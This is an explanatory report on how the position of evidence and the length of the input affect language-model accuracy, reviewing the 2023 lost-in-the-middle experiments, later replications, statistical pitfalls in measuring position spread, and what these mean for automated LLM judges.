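# How the position and length of input affect language models, and what this means for automated raters

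## How a model reads a prompt, and what can vary in it

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. The prompt is the text that a user or another program supplies. Many uses of these models, such as asking about a contract or grading an essay, involve putting material in a prompt and asking a question about it. The answer should depend on the material, but it can also depend on things that have no bearing on the question, such as where the relevant passage appears, how much other text surrounds it and how the prompt is laid out. The best-known example is the lost-in-the-middle effect, a drop in accuracy when the relevant passage is in the middle of a long input. Liu, Lin and colleagues described it in *Lost in the Middle* after experiments in 2023.

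These effects do the most harm where nobody checks each output. Companies and researchers now use language models as automated raters, or judges, to compare or score thousands of texts at a time. A person who gets a poor summary may notice, but when a judge misses a sentence on page 60 of a transcript, the wrong grade it returns looks like any other grade.

### Tokens and the context window

Before a model can process text, software cuts it into tokens. These are units from a fixed vocabulary, usually a word or part of a word. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) presented one of the first models of the modern type, a translation system with a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English and German together. For English text, the research group Epoch AI assumes four tokens for every three words.

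The model computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next, given the tokens so far. *Out of One, Many* (2022), a paper on simulating human samples with GPT-3, gives the example that "home" is likely after "Can you come" and "bananas" is not, while the reverse is true after "Can you eat". Software then picks a token according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model computes again. Because the choice usually involves chance, the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. Anyone who gets a new answer after changing a prompt therefore first has to check whether the old prompt would have produced it too.

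The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. It was small at first because, as Liu and colleagues note, the memory and computation that a transformer needs grow with the square of the input's length. Developers often trained early models with windows of 512 to 2,048 tokens (2,048 tokens is about 1,500 words). Epoch AI estimates that the longest windows grew about thirtyfold a year from mid-2023, and lists 100,000 tokens for Claude 2 in July 2023, 2 million for Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024 and 10 million for Llama 4 Scout in April 2025. Several large models of 2026 have windows of about a million tokens. The page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. The pages for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) both list one million, or roughly 750,000 words.

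A model with a large window can accept a long text but may not use it well, as Mai and Attia point out in *HELM Long Context*, a comparison of ten models with windows from 300,000 to 10 million tokens. For each model it tested, Epoch AI fitted a line to accuracy at different input lengths on two benchmarks, then used the line to estimate the length at which the model would score 80 percent. The estimate was about 460 tokens for Llama 4 Scout, which has a window of 10 million, and about 877,000 for the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has a window a tenth that size. The second figure is partly extrapolated, since one of the benchmarks stopped at 192,000 tokens, and both models are now old. Still, the size of a model's window was a poor guide to how much of it the model could use.

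### Inside the transformer

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers. The transformer of Vaswani and colleagues had an encoder that processed the source sentence and a decoder that wrote the translation one token at a time. Decoder-only models drop the encoder and run both the prompt and the answer through a single stack of layers.

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in the 2017 design). The vectors then pass through a series of layers, each with two steps. The first step is attention. For every token, the model computes a score against each token it may draw on, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and forms a weighted sum of the information those tokens carry. In "the customer sent the voucher back because it had expired", the vector for "it" can take in a lot of information from "voucher". Every visible token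 gets a weight above zero, so each token added to the prompt takes some share of the total, however small, even if it is irrelevant. In the second step, a small neural network processes each token's vector separately.

In a decoder, a causal mask restricts attention so that each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Developers train the model to predict each token in a text from the ones before it, and without the mask, the model could use the token it is supposed to predict. The mask sets the attention scores for all later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their attention weights zero.

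The mask lets the first token influence every other token, but no later token can influence the first. The last token can draw on the whole input, and Lee (2025) stresses in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* that its vector alone yields the next word. Everything the model needs from a long document therefore has to end up in that one vector. The mask also makes the order of a question and a document affect the computation, even when both orders mean the same thing to a human reader. Every vector in the document can reflect a question that comes before it, but none can reflect a question that comes after it.

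The theory of position effects also involves residual connections and repeated attention. A residual connection adds the result of each step to its input vector, so the step amends the vector rather than replacing it. Repeated attention mixes the tokens' vectors and makes them more alike, and Lee describes residual connections as a way for each token to keep its identity for longer.

The other part is positional encoding. Without a mask, attention does not account for word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" would be the same collection of words. Vaswani and colleagues therefore added sine and cosine values to each token's vector based on the token's position in the sequence. Many later models use relative schemes such as rotary encoding, which make the attention score between two tokens depend partly on the distance between them. According to *On the Emergence of Position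 Bias in Transformers* (2025), the causal mask favours early tokens more strongly as the number of layers grows, while relative encodings partly offset this. Both parts treat a passage differently depending on its position, although neither was designed to rank passages by importance.

### Retrieved passages and written-out reasoning

Software often assembles long prompts. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system looks for passages related to the user's question, a program pastes the best matches into the prompt, and the model answers from them. Liu and colleagues cite commercial search products such as Bing Chat as an example. Some of the passages will usually be useless. The search system's settings determine the number and order of passages, so the prompt's length and the useful passage's position vary from one question to the next without anyone choosing them.

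The model's own output also adds to the text. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user prompts the model to write out intermediate steps before the answer. *Dive into Deep Learning*, a 2021 textbook that has been updated since, describes two ways to do this: show the model a few worked examples with their reasoning, or add "Let's think step by step" before the answer. Thinking models write out these steps without being asked. Developers typically train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, and their responses are longer than those of other models, as Epoch AI notes in *The huge potential implications of long context inference*. Users can often set the amount of reasoning. OpenAI offers five levels of reasoning effort for GPT-6 Astra, from low to max.

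When a model writes out its reasoning, each token becomes part of the text that later tokens can draw on. If the model copies the key sentence from the middle of a document into its reasoning, that sentence also appears near the end, right before the answer. This could weaken a position effect a lot, provided that the model finds the sentence.

### A judge and its prompt

Judges are popular because they are cheap and often agree with people. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier result in which strong models matched human preferences more than 80 percent of the time. Developers also use judges' verdicts to train other models, so a judge's errors can spread to those models.

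There are two main formats. In pairwise judging, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one. In pointwise judging, it sees one answer and gives it a score, often with the help of a rubric, a list of criteria or a description of what each score means. (*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists a third form, listwise judging.)

Suppose an airline has two versions of a support assistant and wants to know which one handles refunds better. Its pairwise prompt might have five parts:

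1. The instructions tell the judge to compare two draft replies to a customer and choose the better one.
2. The rubric puts correctness first and clarity second. It adds that the airline refunds a ticket in the form in which the customer paid.
3. The transcript contains 30,000 words of correspondence with the customer about several bookings, or about 40,000 tokens. In one exchange, halfway through, the customer mentions having paid for the cancelled flight with a voucher.
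4. The candidate answers follow. Reply A promises money back to the customer's credit card, and reply B promises a new voucher.
5. The output format asks for a single letter.

The voucher reply is right, and the judge can determine this only from one sentence in the transcript. That sentence is the evidence, the part of the input that the model needs to answer correctly.

Four things about this prompt can change while the right verdict stays the same. Researchers don't always distinguish between them. Lee uses "position bias" for a model's tendency to focus on certain regions of its input, while Xu and colleagues use it for a judge's preference for the first or second answer. A judge could easily have one of these biases without the other.

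A tester can change the position of the evidence by moving the voucher exchange from the middle of the transcript to the start or the end and leaving everything else alone. The customer still paid with a voucher, so the voucher reply is still right, and any change in accuracy is a position effect. Liu and colleagues use the same reasoning when they shuffle documents in a prompt, because the desired answer doesn't depend on the documents' order. In a transcript, order can carry meaning, so the test needs evidence that stays true wherever it appears. For example, if the customer later writes that it was a credit card after all, moving the voucher exchange past that correction changes the facts of the case.

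The tester can increase the total length by adding correspondence about other trips. None of it concerns the payment for this flight, so it shouldn't change the judge's decision. If accuracy drops, that is a length effect, but it is harder to isolate than a position effect. The tester can move the evidence without changing the length, but adding text always puts the evidence further from at least one end. Text added before the evidence pushes it towards the end, and text added evenly on both sides keeps it in the middle but further from both ends.

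The added text can also make the task itself harder. Longer tasks are often more complex, so the company Chroma held complexity constant in its experiments and varied only the input length. In the airline's case, extra messages about the weather are just padding, but messages about a voucher for a different flight are distractors, text that resembles the evidence in topic but doesn't answer the question. A judge that makes mistakes when distractors are added may have more trouble with similar material than with length. The length of the two replies is a separate matter. A longer reply may be better, so a judge that prefers it isn't necessarily wrong.

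Swapping the two replies changes their order but not their quality, so the judge should choose the voucher reply both times, and its output should change from B to A. A judge that writes "B" both times has reversed its verdict. Order bias is the tendency to favour an answer because of its position. It can appear even in a prompt of a few hundred tokens, where all the text is close together.

The wording and layout of the prompt can also vary. The airline could put the rubric below the transcript, mark the parts with tags instead of headings, or write "select the stronger reply" instead of "choose the better one". The verdict should stay the same as long as the instructions mean the same. Wording and layout can affect pointwise judging too, even though it has no second answer to swap. Xu and colleagues argue that a rubric with a description for each score works like a multiple-choice question.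 Most of the six judges they tested favoured scores at particular positions in the list, some towards the first and others towards the last.

Whether this kind of change preserves the prompt's meaning is a matter of judgement, more so than with the other three. Replacing "correct" with "helpful" in the rubric would change what the airline is asking, so a different verdict would not be an error. If the airline asks for a letter and a short explanation, their order affects more than formatting. When the explanation comes first, the judge can draw on it to pick the letter. The causal mask prevents this if the letter comes first, and the explanation can then only justify a choice already made.

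For all four changes, testers can measure the flip rate, which is the share of items on which the verdict changes. Every flip means that at least one of the two verdicts was wrong. Some flips will come from random token sampling, and repeated runs of the unchanged prompt show how many. A low flip rate doesn't prove that the verdicts are correct, because a judge that overlooks the voucher sentence wherever it appears, and prefers the card reply every time, has a flip rate of zero.

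## The 2023 experiments that found the dip in the middle

Within a few months in 2023, OpenAI released a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with a context window of 16,000 tokens, and Anthropic released a version of Claude with a window of 100,000. *Information overload*, an article for general readers by Liu, Paranjape and colleagues, explains that long windows were appealing because a developer could put all the relevant material into the prompt instead of maintaining a search system. That only works if the model can use a fact wherever it appears. Ivgi and colleagues had already compared placing the relevant paragraph at the start of the input with placing it at a random point. For *Lost in the Middle*, Liu and colleagues moved it in steps from the first position to the last.

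### One answer among many passages

The first task used 2,655 questions from NaturalQuestions-Open, a dataset of Google queries that human annotators matched to answers in Wikipedia. For each question, Liu and colleagues put 10, 20 or 30 numbered passages in the prompt, exactly one of which contained the answer. The prompt began with an instruction to use only the search results provided, and ended with the question. In one example, the question is "who got the first nobel prize in physics", and the model has to pick out the passage that names Wilhelm Röntgen from others about Asian Americans in science, Norwegian Americans and the physicist Maria Goeppert Mayer.

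The distractors were hard because they were relevant to the question. The researchers used a search program called Contriever to rank chunks of Wikipedia by relevance, then took the highest-ranked chunks that contained none of the accepted answers. They listed these from most to least relevant and inserted the answer passage at a fixed place, such as first, fifth or tenth. Liu and colleagues give the maximum passage length as 100 tokens in the paper, but describe the answer passage as about 100 words in the notes to their code. The figure in words fits the prompt length better, because prompts with 20 passages averaged 2,946 tokens for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

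An output counted as correct if it contained any of the accepted answers. The models always output the most likely next token, so random sampling can't explain the differences between positions. Liu and colleagues also tested each model without any passages, which shows how many questions it could answer from training alone, and with only the answer passage, which shows how well it did when there were no other passages to search through.

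Accuracy in percent, with the answer passage at five positions among 20:

| Model | No passages | Answer passage alone | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1 | 88.3 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3 | 76.1 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5 | 81.9 | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 |
| LongChat-13B (16K) | 35.0 | 83.4 | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 |

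GPT-3.5-Turbo had the largest position spread, the gap between a model's best and worst positions. Its accuracy fell by 22 percentage points when the answer passage moved from first to tenth. With the passage in tenth place, it did worse than with no passages at all. With 30 passages, the 16,000-token version of the model scored below its no-passage baseline at all five tested positions between the two ends, with a low of 50.5 percent. The instruction to use only the search results may have contributed to this, because a model that follows it and fails to find the right passage can't answer from what it learned in training. The other models never dropped below their no-passage scores.

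The shape of the curve varied a lot between models, although it is often drawn as a neat U. LongChat had a strong primacy effect and hardly any recency effect. GPT-3.5-Turbo's score dropped early, with most of the 22-point fall coming between the first and fifth positions. The scores of Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct varied by only four to five points across positions. With 2,655 questions, the standard error of each score is about one point, so those spreads are probably real, but a half-point difference between neighbouring positions isn't worth interpreting.

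A small position spread doesn't make a model more accurate. Claude-1.3 had a smaller spread than GPT-3.5-Turbo, but averaged over the five positions, it got about 58 percent right, while GPT-3.5-Turbo got about 61 percent.

Adding passages hurt most when the answer was away from the ends. When the 16,000-token version of GPT-3.5-Turbo was given 30 passages instead of 10, its accuracy fell from 76.9 to 73.4 percent with the answer first, and from 61.0 to 50.5 percent with the answer in the worst position. The added passages were distractors, so this comparison can't separate the effect of length from that of having more similar material to confuse with the answer. A larger context window made almost no difference. On prompts that fitted into both versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo, the scores were within 0.3 points of each other at every position, and the same was true of the two versions of Claude-1.3.

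Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 500 questions because running the full experiment would have cost more than $6,000. GPT-4 was more accurate than the other models, but like them, it did best when the answer was at the start or end of the input.

The answer key was sometimes wrong, which could have caused the dip. For example, it listed Robert Griffin III as a free agent, while the copy of Wikipedia used for the passages had him playing for the Baltimore Ravens. A model could therefore answer correctly from a "distractor" and be marked wrong. But the dip remained when the researchers kept only unambiguous questions. It also remained when they replaced the hard distractors with random Wikipedia passages, although all the models became more accurate. A model can often find the answer passage among random ones by looking for words from the question, so the dip can't come only from trouble telling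 relevant passages from similar ones.

The models might also have learned to expect the best search results first, so the researchers shuffled the distractors and told the models that the results were in random order. Accuracy fell slightly when the answer was at the very start and rose slightly when it was elsewhere. An expectation of ranked results may explain a little of the primacy effect, but the curve kept most of its shape.

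### Looking up random identifiers

The second task still required models to find information in the prompt, but removed most of the need to understand it. The prompt contained a list of key-value pairs, and the model had to return the value for a given key. Keys and values were random identifiers such as "2a8d601d-1d69-4e64-9f90-8ad825a74195". Liu and colleagues chose them to remove the features of ordinary language, which might affect models in different ways. Random identifiers also meant that a model had to get the correct value from the prompt, whereas in the first task GPT-3.5-Turbo could answer more than half of the questions from its training alone.

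The lists had 75, 140 or 300 pairs, with 500 test cases for each length. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, these came to about 3,800, 7,000 and 15,000 tokens, since random strings take up many tokens. Both versions of Claude-1.3 were nearly perfect at all three lengths, but the other models had trouble, especially with 140 or 300 pairs. MPT-30B-Instruct and both versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo did worst when the pair they had to find was in the middle of the list. On 300 pairs, the accuracy of the 16,000-token version of GPT-3.5-Turbo dropped to 45.6 percent at its worst position.

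LongChat's results show that a position test can measure something other than how well a model reads its input. When LongChat was given 140 key-value pairs with the right one at the start of the list, it tended to write code to look up the key instead of giving the value. An output counted as correct only if it contained the value, so these responses failed. A tester who saw only the scores might have concluded that the model overlooked the start of the list.

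Claude-1.3 could find an exact match anywhere among 300 pairs, but with 20 passages it answered less than 61 percent of the questions correctly, wherever the answer was. It is hard to explain both results by lost information alone. Evidently, a model can locate a string and still fail to recognise which of 20 similar passages answers a question. A perfect score on a lookup test is therefore weak evidence that a judge will find the decisive sentence in a transcript, because the judge's prompt doesn't repeat that sentence word for word.

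### How far the results reach

Within each setting of the passage task, only the position of the answer passage changed, so the differences are effects of position alone. The large differences are also unlikely to be noise, given the number of questions. It's less clear how far these effects carry over to other uses.

The inputs were short by current standards. Prompts with 30 passages averaged about 4,400 tokens for GPT-3.5-Turbo, while the airline's transcript in the earlier example has 40,000. Each prompt also asked for a short fact and had a single relevant passage, except in a case study where Liu and colleagues used ordinary search results, and several passages or none might contain the answer. Neither task required combining statements from different places, which a judge often has to do, such as a promise early in a conversation and a complaint much later. The prompts also asked for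 the answer straight away, so models did not write out reasoning in which they could first copy the relevant passage.

The most obvious limit of these experiments is that all the models date from 2023 or earlier. But *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* found that a later model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could answer simple factual questions accurately wherever the relevant text was, even when the input nearly filled its context window. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) still used the same design, testing eight newer models with 20 documents and the same five positions.

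### The search for a cause

Liu and colleagues call their work on the causes of the dip preliminary. They first looked at the architecture. Their main models were all decoder-only, so the causal mask kept each passage from drawing on anything after it. The encoder in an encoder-decoder model has no such mask, so its vectors for a passage can reflect the passages on both sides. This could help the model judge which passage matters most.

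"Lost in the Middle" tested two encoder-decoder models, Flan-UL2 and Flan-T5-XXL. Flan-UL2 was trained on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, and on prompts within that length its accuracy differed by 1.9 points between the best and worst positions for the relevant passage. For the decoder-only models, the difference was 4 to almost 16 points with 10 passages, the only setting that typically fits into 2,048 tokens. On longer prompts, Flan-UL2 also became less accurate when the relevant passage was in the middle. The same happened to Flan-T5-XXL, which was trained on inputs of 512 tokens, as the prompts grew.

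This fits the idea that the mask plays a part, but it doesn't prove it, because the Flan models also differ from the others in training data and size. Unfamiliar length seems to matter too, but it can't be the whole explanation, because MPT-30B-Instruct, which was trained on sequences of 8,192 tokens, still had a spread of several points on far shorter prompts.

The next possible cause was instruction tuning, the stage in which developers train a model on examples of instructions and good responses. The instruction usually comes at the start of these examples, so this stage might teach a model to give the start of its input more weight. MPT-30B was a good test case because its developers had released versions from before and after instruction tuning. Both versions did better when the relevant information was near the start or end of the input than when it was in the middle. The gap between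 the best and worst positions was nearly 10 points for the untuned version and about 4 for the tuned one, so if anything, tuning reduced the problem.

Earlier studies of untuned models had found only a recency effect. Liu and colleagues suspect that those studies missed the primacy effect because their models had fewer than a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They ran the 20-passage task on Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The smallest did best with the answer near the end and showed hardly any benefit from having it at the start, while the two larger models had the U-shaped curve.

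Extra training on instructions and human preferences cut the spread from about 20 points to 10 for the Llama-2 model with 13 billion parameters, but changed it very little for the one with 70 billion. Three sizes of one model family aren't enough to establish a general rule. They do show that a larger model can have a position effect that a smaller one lacks, so it would have been a mistake in 2023 to assume that the next size up would fix the problem.

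### The comparison with human memory

Psychologists have long known of a similar curve in people. *RECAPP-XPR*, a paper on a smartphone app for memory experiments, describes the free-recall test, in which participants see a list of words one at a time and then recall as many as they can in any order. They tend to remember more words from the beginning and end of the list than from the middle, which psychologists call the serial-position effect. Liu and colleagues briefly mention the resemblance and find it a little surprising, since attention can in principle retrieve any token in the input equally well. The two curves may have different causes, because a person recalling the words no longer has the list, whereas a model can draw on the whole prompt until it finishes its answer.

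Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, trained small models from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. One task was to recall the whole list, and the other was to recall only the last few words. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks together developed a U-shaped curve. A larger Llama model remained almost perfect across the list, although it now began its recall from both ends. The researchers see the dip as an adaptation to the mix of demands in training.

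Their experiment is relevant to two of the possible causes discussed earlier, architecture and model size. An encoder-decoder model trained to recall whole lists showed no advantage for early words, which matches Flan-UL2's results on short prompts. But the GPT-2 models did show primacy, even though they are far smaller than the smallest Llama-2. Small size alone therefore can't prevent primacy, and the training task must matter as well. It is uncertain how much of this applies to models trained on ordinary text, because these models were trained only on artificial lists.

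### Putting the question before and after the material

The result for encoder-decoder models suggested a simple remedy, so Liu and colleagues put the question both before and after the passages. In the standard prompt the question came only at the end, where the causal mask kept it from influencing the vectors for the passages.

This made all the models nearly perfect on the lookup task at all three lengths. With 300 pairs, the 16,000-token version of GPT-3.5-Turbo went from 45.6 percent accuracy at its worst position to 100 percent. It barely helped on the passage task, where accuracy rose slightly when the answer was at the very start and fell slightly everywhere else.

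Having the question early probably helps more with key-value pairs because a model that already has the key only needs to check each pair for a match. Hard distractors also match the question, since the search program picked them for that reason, so having the question early does less to single out the right passage. A transcript full of messages about vouchers is closer to the case with hard distractors.

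Later work agrees that prompt order matters but doesn't identify a single best order. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) reports that accuracy on multiple-choice questions about a passage was more than 14 points higher when the passage came before the question and options than when it came after them. When the options come first, the mask prevents their vectors from reflecting the passage. By contrast, OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1* recommends putting instructions both above and below a long text, or above it if they appear only once. The result and the advice are compatible if instructions tell the model what to look for, while the options are what it has to compare with the text. However, OpenAI gives no figures for its advice, and GPT-4.1 doesn't reason before it answers.

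Repeating the entire prompt goes further, because every part of the second copy can draw on all of the first. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tested this on seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek. When the models did not reason step by step, repetition significantly improved results in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test and significantly worsened them in none, by a fairly lenient statistical standard. The largest gains came on tasks that the researchers designed to show the benefit. When Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had to give the 25th name in a list of 50, repetition raised its accuracy from 21 to 97 percent. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops had no effect, so the gains came from the repeated content.

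Leviathan and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which repeating only the question brought no gain, a result much like that of the 2023 passage task. Repeating the whole prompt is less practical for long material, since it would turn a 40,000-token transcript into 80,000 tokens. It also did little for models that reasoned step by step, with five improvements, one loss and 22 ties. The researchers had expected this because such reasoning often begins by restating parts of the prompt.

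## Repeating the position experiments on newer models

Since 2025, several groups have repeated the 2023 experiment on newer models, and their results seem to conflict. Some found that accuracy was about the same wherever the evidence appeared, as Chroma did across 11 positions, while others saw it drop by 50 points when the evidence was in the middle. But the groups surrounded the evidence with very different text, and some used too few questions to detect a small effect.

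### Twenty documents and eight models

The closest repeat of the 2023 experiments is *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, by Li, Li and colleagues. They tested eight models, including Qwen3-1.7B (1.7 billion parameters), DeepSeek-V4 (1.6 trillion) and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The 2023 data exist only in English, so they took their questions from MLQA, a multilingual question-answering dataset. They kept the 2023 setup of 20 documents per prompt and five answer positions, and report using 500 questions in each of four languages.

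Li and colleagues summarise each curve by its position spread. If *a(p)* is the model's accuracy with the answer document in position *p*, then

position spread = max *a(p)* − min *a(p)*

These are the spreads in percentage points, with thinking mode off:

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
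| Qwen3-30B | 2.3 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

In English, the spread was 6.8 points for the smallest model and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. GPT-3.5-Turbo's was 22 points in 2023. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have smaller position effects, but most of that trend comes from the smallest model. DeepSeek-V4 has 200 times as many parameters as Qwen3-8B, yet both had an average spread of 4.1 points over the four languages.

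In an appendix, Li and colleagues note that most of the models still did better with the document at the start or end than in the middle. This U-shaped pattern is shallow, with spreads of two or three points.

### How much spread comes from chance

The difference between a model's best and worst scores across positions can never be negative, so random variation inflates it. Even a model with no position effect would score slightly higher at some positions than at others by chance, and this measure is the gap between the highest and lowest of those scores.

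The size of this error is easy to estimate. Suppose a model gets 80 percent of the questions right wherever the document is. With 500 questions, each of the five scores has a standard error of about 1.8 points. If the scores varied independently, the best and worst would differ by about 4.2 points on average. In fact they move together, because the same questions appear at every position and a hard question tends to be hard everywhere. If the answers at different positions correlate at 0.8, the expected gap is about 1.9 points. This is the report's own calculation, and the general formula for five positions is

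expected spread from chance ≈ 2.33 × √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*) × √(1 − *r*)

where *a* is accuracy, *n* the number of questions and *r* the correlation. The factor 2.33 is the average distance between the largest and smallest of five draws from a normal distribution, in standard deviations.

By this yardstick, Qwen3-1.7B's 6.8-point spread is probably a real effect. The English spreads of the six largest models, all between 2.1 and 2.8 points, could reflect a small effect or none. The test may also have used fewer than 500 questions, which would mean more noise. With 500 questions, each marked right or wrong, accuracy moves in steps of 0.2 points, so spreads of 3.5 or 2.3 points can't occur.

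The U shape in the appendix is better evidence than any single spread. If the differences were pure chance, the lowest point should turn up in different places for different models. (The models did all answer the same questions, so they may share some of their luck.)

A tester can avoid the inflated measure by choosing a comparison in advance. *Mixing Matters* (Behera, Solanki and Anand, 2026) subtracted accuracy in the middle from accuracy at the start. This difference can be negative, so it averages zero when position has no effect. The paper then drew 10,000 random samples of questions, keeping each question's results at all ten positions together to preserve the correlation between positions. One small, older transformer, tested on 800 questions, was 5.2 points more accurate at the start than in the middle, with a 95 percent interval of 3.2 to 7.2. A sample of that size can establish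 a five-point effect but leaves a one-point effect in doubt.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Make Position Uninformative*, instead shuffled each question's results across positions at random. This removes any position effect but leaves every question as hard as it was. If the real curve varies no more than the shuffled ones, there is no good reason to think the model has a position effect. Both methods need the result for every question at every position, so a tester should keep those results and not just the averages.

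### Easy and hard distractors

The other weakness of the Li experiment is that the researchers drew the 19 distractors at random from the same dataset, which made the right document easier to pick out than it would have been among passages chosen for their relevance to the question.

Ma and colleagues went back to the hard distractors of 2023. Before any training of their own, they measured the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 452 questions with 10, 20 and 30 documents. The five positions are spaced from the first document to the last:

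| Documents | First | Second position | Third position | Fourth position | Last | Position spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67.9 | 63.5 | 62.4 | 61.5 | 65.3 | 6.4 |
| 20 | 67.0 | 60.0 | 59.5 | 58.8 | 62.4 | 8.2 |
| 30 | 67.3 | 54.6 | 53.8 | 56.4 | 63.1 | 13.5 |

Increasing the number of other documents from 9 to 29 made almost no difference when the answer was in the first document, but lowered the score by more than eight points when the answer was in the middle. An average over positions would have shown a moderate loss from longer input without showing where it came from.

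The spread of 8.2 points with 20 documents is more than twice what Li and colleagues measured for Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size. The two figures differ in model generation and scoring as well as in distractors, so they don't isolate the effect of the distractors. But Ma and colleagues also give a reason to expect one. In their simplified account, the attention score of a document *d* has two parts:

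score(*d*) = *βc(d)* + *u(s)*

Here *c(d)* measures how well the document's content matches the question, *β* is the weight of that match, and *u(s)* depends only on the document's slot, *s*. The depth of the U depends on how much *u* varies between slots, compared with the right document's lead in content over the distractors. If the best slot is worth one unit more than the worst, position can't change the ranking when the right document leads by three units, as it might among random documents. But when it leads by only half a unit, a distractor in a better slot can outrank it. The same model, with the same *u*, would then produce a flat curve in the first test and a deep U in the second.

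Fact-checking, a task closer to judging, gave a similar result. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026), five models checked claims against evidence placed at different depths in prompts of 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. They were generally more accurate when the evidence was near the start or end. Accuracy changed more smoothly with depth for the two Qwen3 models than for the Llama models, and Llama-3.1-70B was steadier than Llama-3.1-8B.

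The layout of the prompt can matter as much as the model. Behera and colleagues found that a different template cut one transformer's advantage for material at the start of the input from 7.0 points to 0.5. They also tested state-space models, which carry a running summary of the text forward instead of attending to every earlier token. One had no advantage for the start until the researchers put the question both before and after the documents, which produced an advantage of 10.3 points. Each of these comparisons used at most 200 questions, but the changes are large. A model that shows no position effect with one prompt may therefore show one with another.

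Training can also reduce position effects. Ma and colleagues trained a small add-on to Qwen2.5-7B on 2,300 prompts, with the answer document in a random slot among shuffled distractors. They trained it to reproduce the answer that the model gave when it saw only the right document. With 20 documents, average accuracy rose from 61.5 to 70.9 percent, and accuracy at the worst position rose from 58.8 to 69.5 percent. The researchers favour worst-position accuracy over the spread between positions because the spread can be reduced just by making accuracy worse at the start and end of the input. Worst-position accuracy is also more useful to someone who can't control where the evidence will be, although chance lowers it somewhat, just as it raises the spread.

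### Whether thinking solves the problem

Li and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 with thinking mode on, and accuracy on the document task became more even across positions. They call thinking models "nearly immune" to position effects, though they show this in plots and don't give the spreads as numbers.

They also examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 gave more correct answers across the five positions with thinking than without. In 38 percent of these, the non-thinking model had failed to reconcile conflicting documents. In 28 percent, it had cited supporting documents but missed the most relevant one. They found no clear reason for the rest. This helps explain why thinking raises accuracy, but it explains less about why the curve is flatter, because the questions were selected by counting correct answers at any position. The random distractors also made the test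 mild, and the models had little position effect for thinking to reduce, at least in English.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, used a harder test. They placed a school maths problem either in the middle of a long text or at its end. The surrounding text was neutral prose or other maths problems, with or without worked solutions. In neutral prose, three of the five models in the first round stayed within 4 points of their end-position accuracy with the problem in the middle, at 8,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. Qwen2.5-7B lost about 30 points at the two longer lengths.

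For four newer models, the change in accuracy from end to middle, in percentage points, was:

| Model | Thinking | Solved problems, 64,000 tokens | Unsolved problems, 8,000 tokens | Unsolved problems, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | on | −4 | −32 | −18 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | on | +2 | −20 | −34 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | on | −32 | −56 | −54 |
| GLM-5.1 | off | +2 | −36 | −50 |

Three of the four models were almost unaffected by position among solved problems, but all four lost a lot of accuracy among unsolved ones, with or without thinking. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose accuracy Li and colleagues found to vary little with position when thinking was on, showed the same pattern. It lost nothing among solved problems at any length, but 14 to 22 points among unsolved ones. Each score comes from only 50 problems, and when we reran the longest length, DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy at the middle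 position was 90 percent instead of 76. Differences of 10 points between models therefore mean little, but chance can't explain a consistent loss across four models and three lengths.

The kind of failure is less clear. In the first round, 76 percent of wrong answers matched the answer to a surrounding problem when the target problem was in the middle, compared with 22 percent when it was at the end. The models often seem to have solved the wrong problem. When Zhang and colleagues added a second copy of the target problem at the end of the 8,000-token prompts, all nine models came within 4 points of their end-position accuracy. Solved problems need no answer, so the target stands out more among them than among unsolved problems. Zhang and colleagues accept that interference from similar questions may explain their result.

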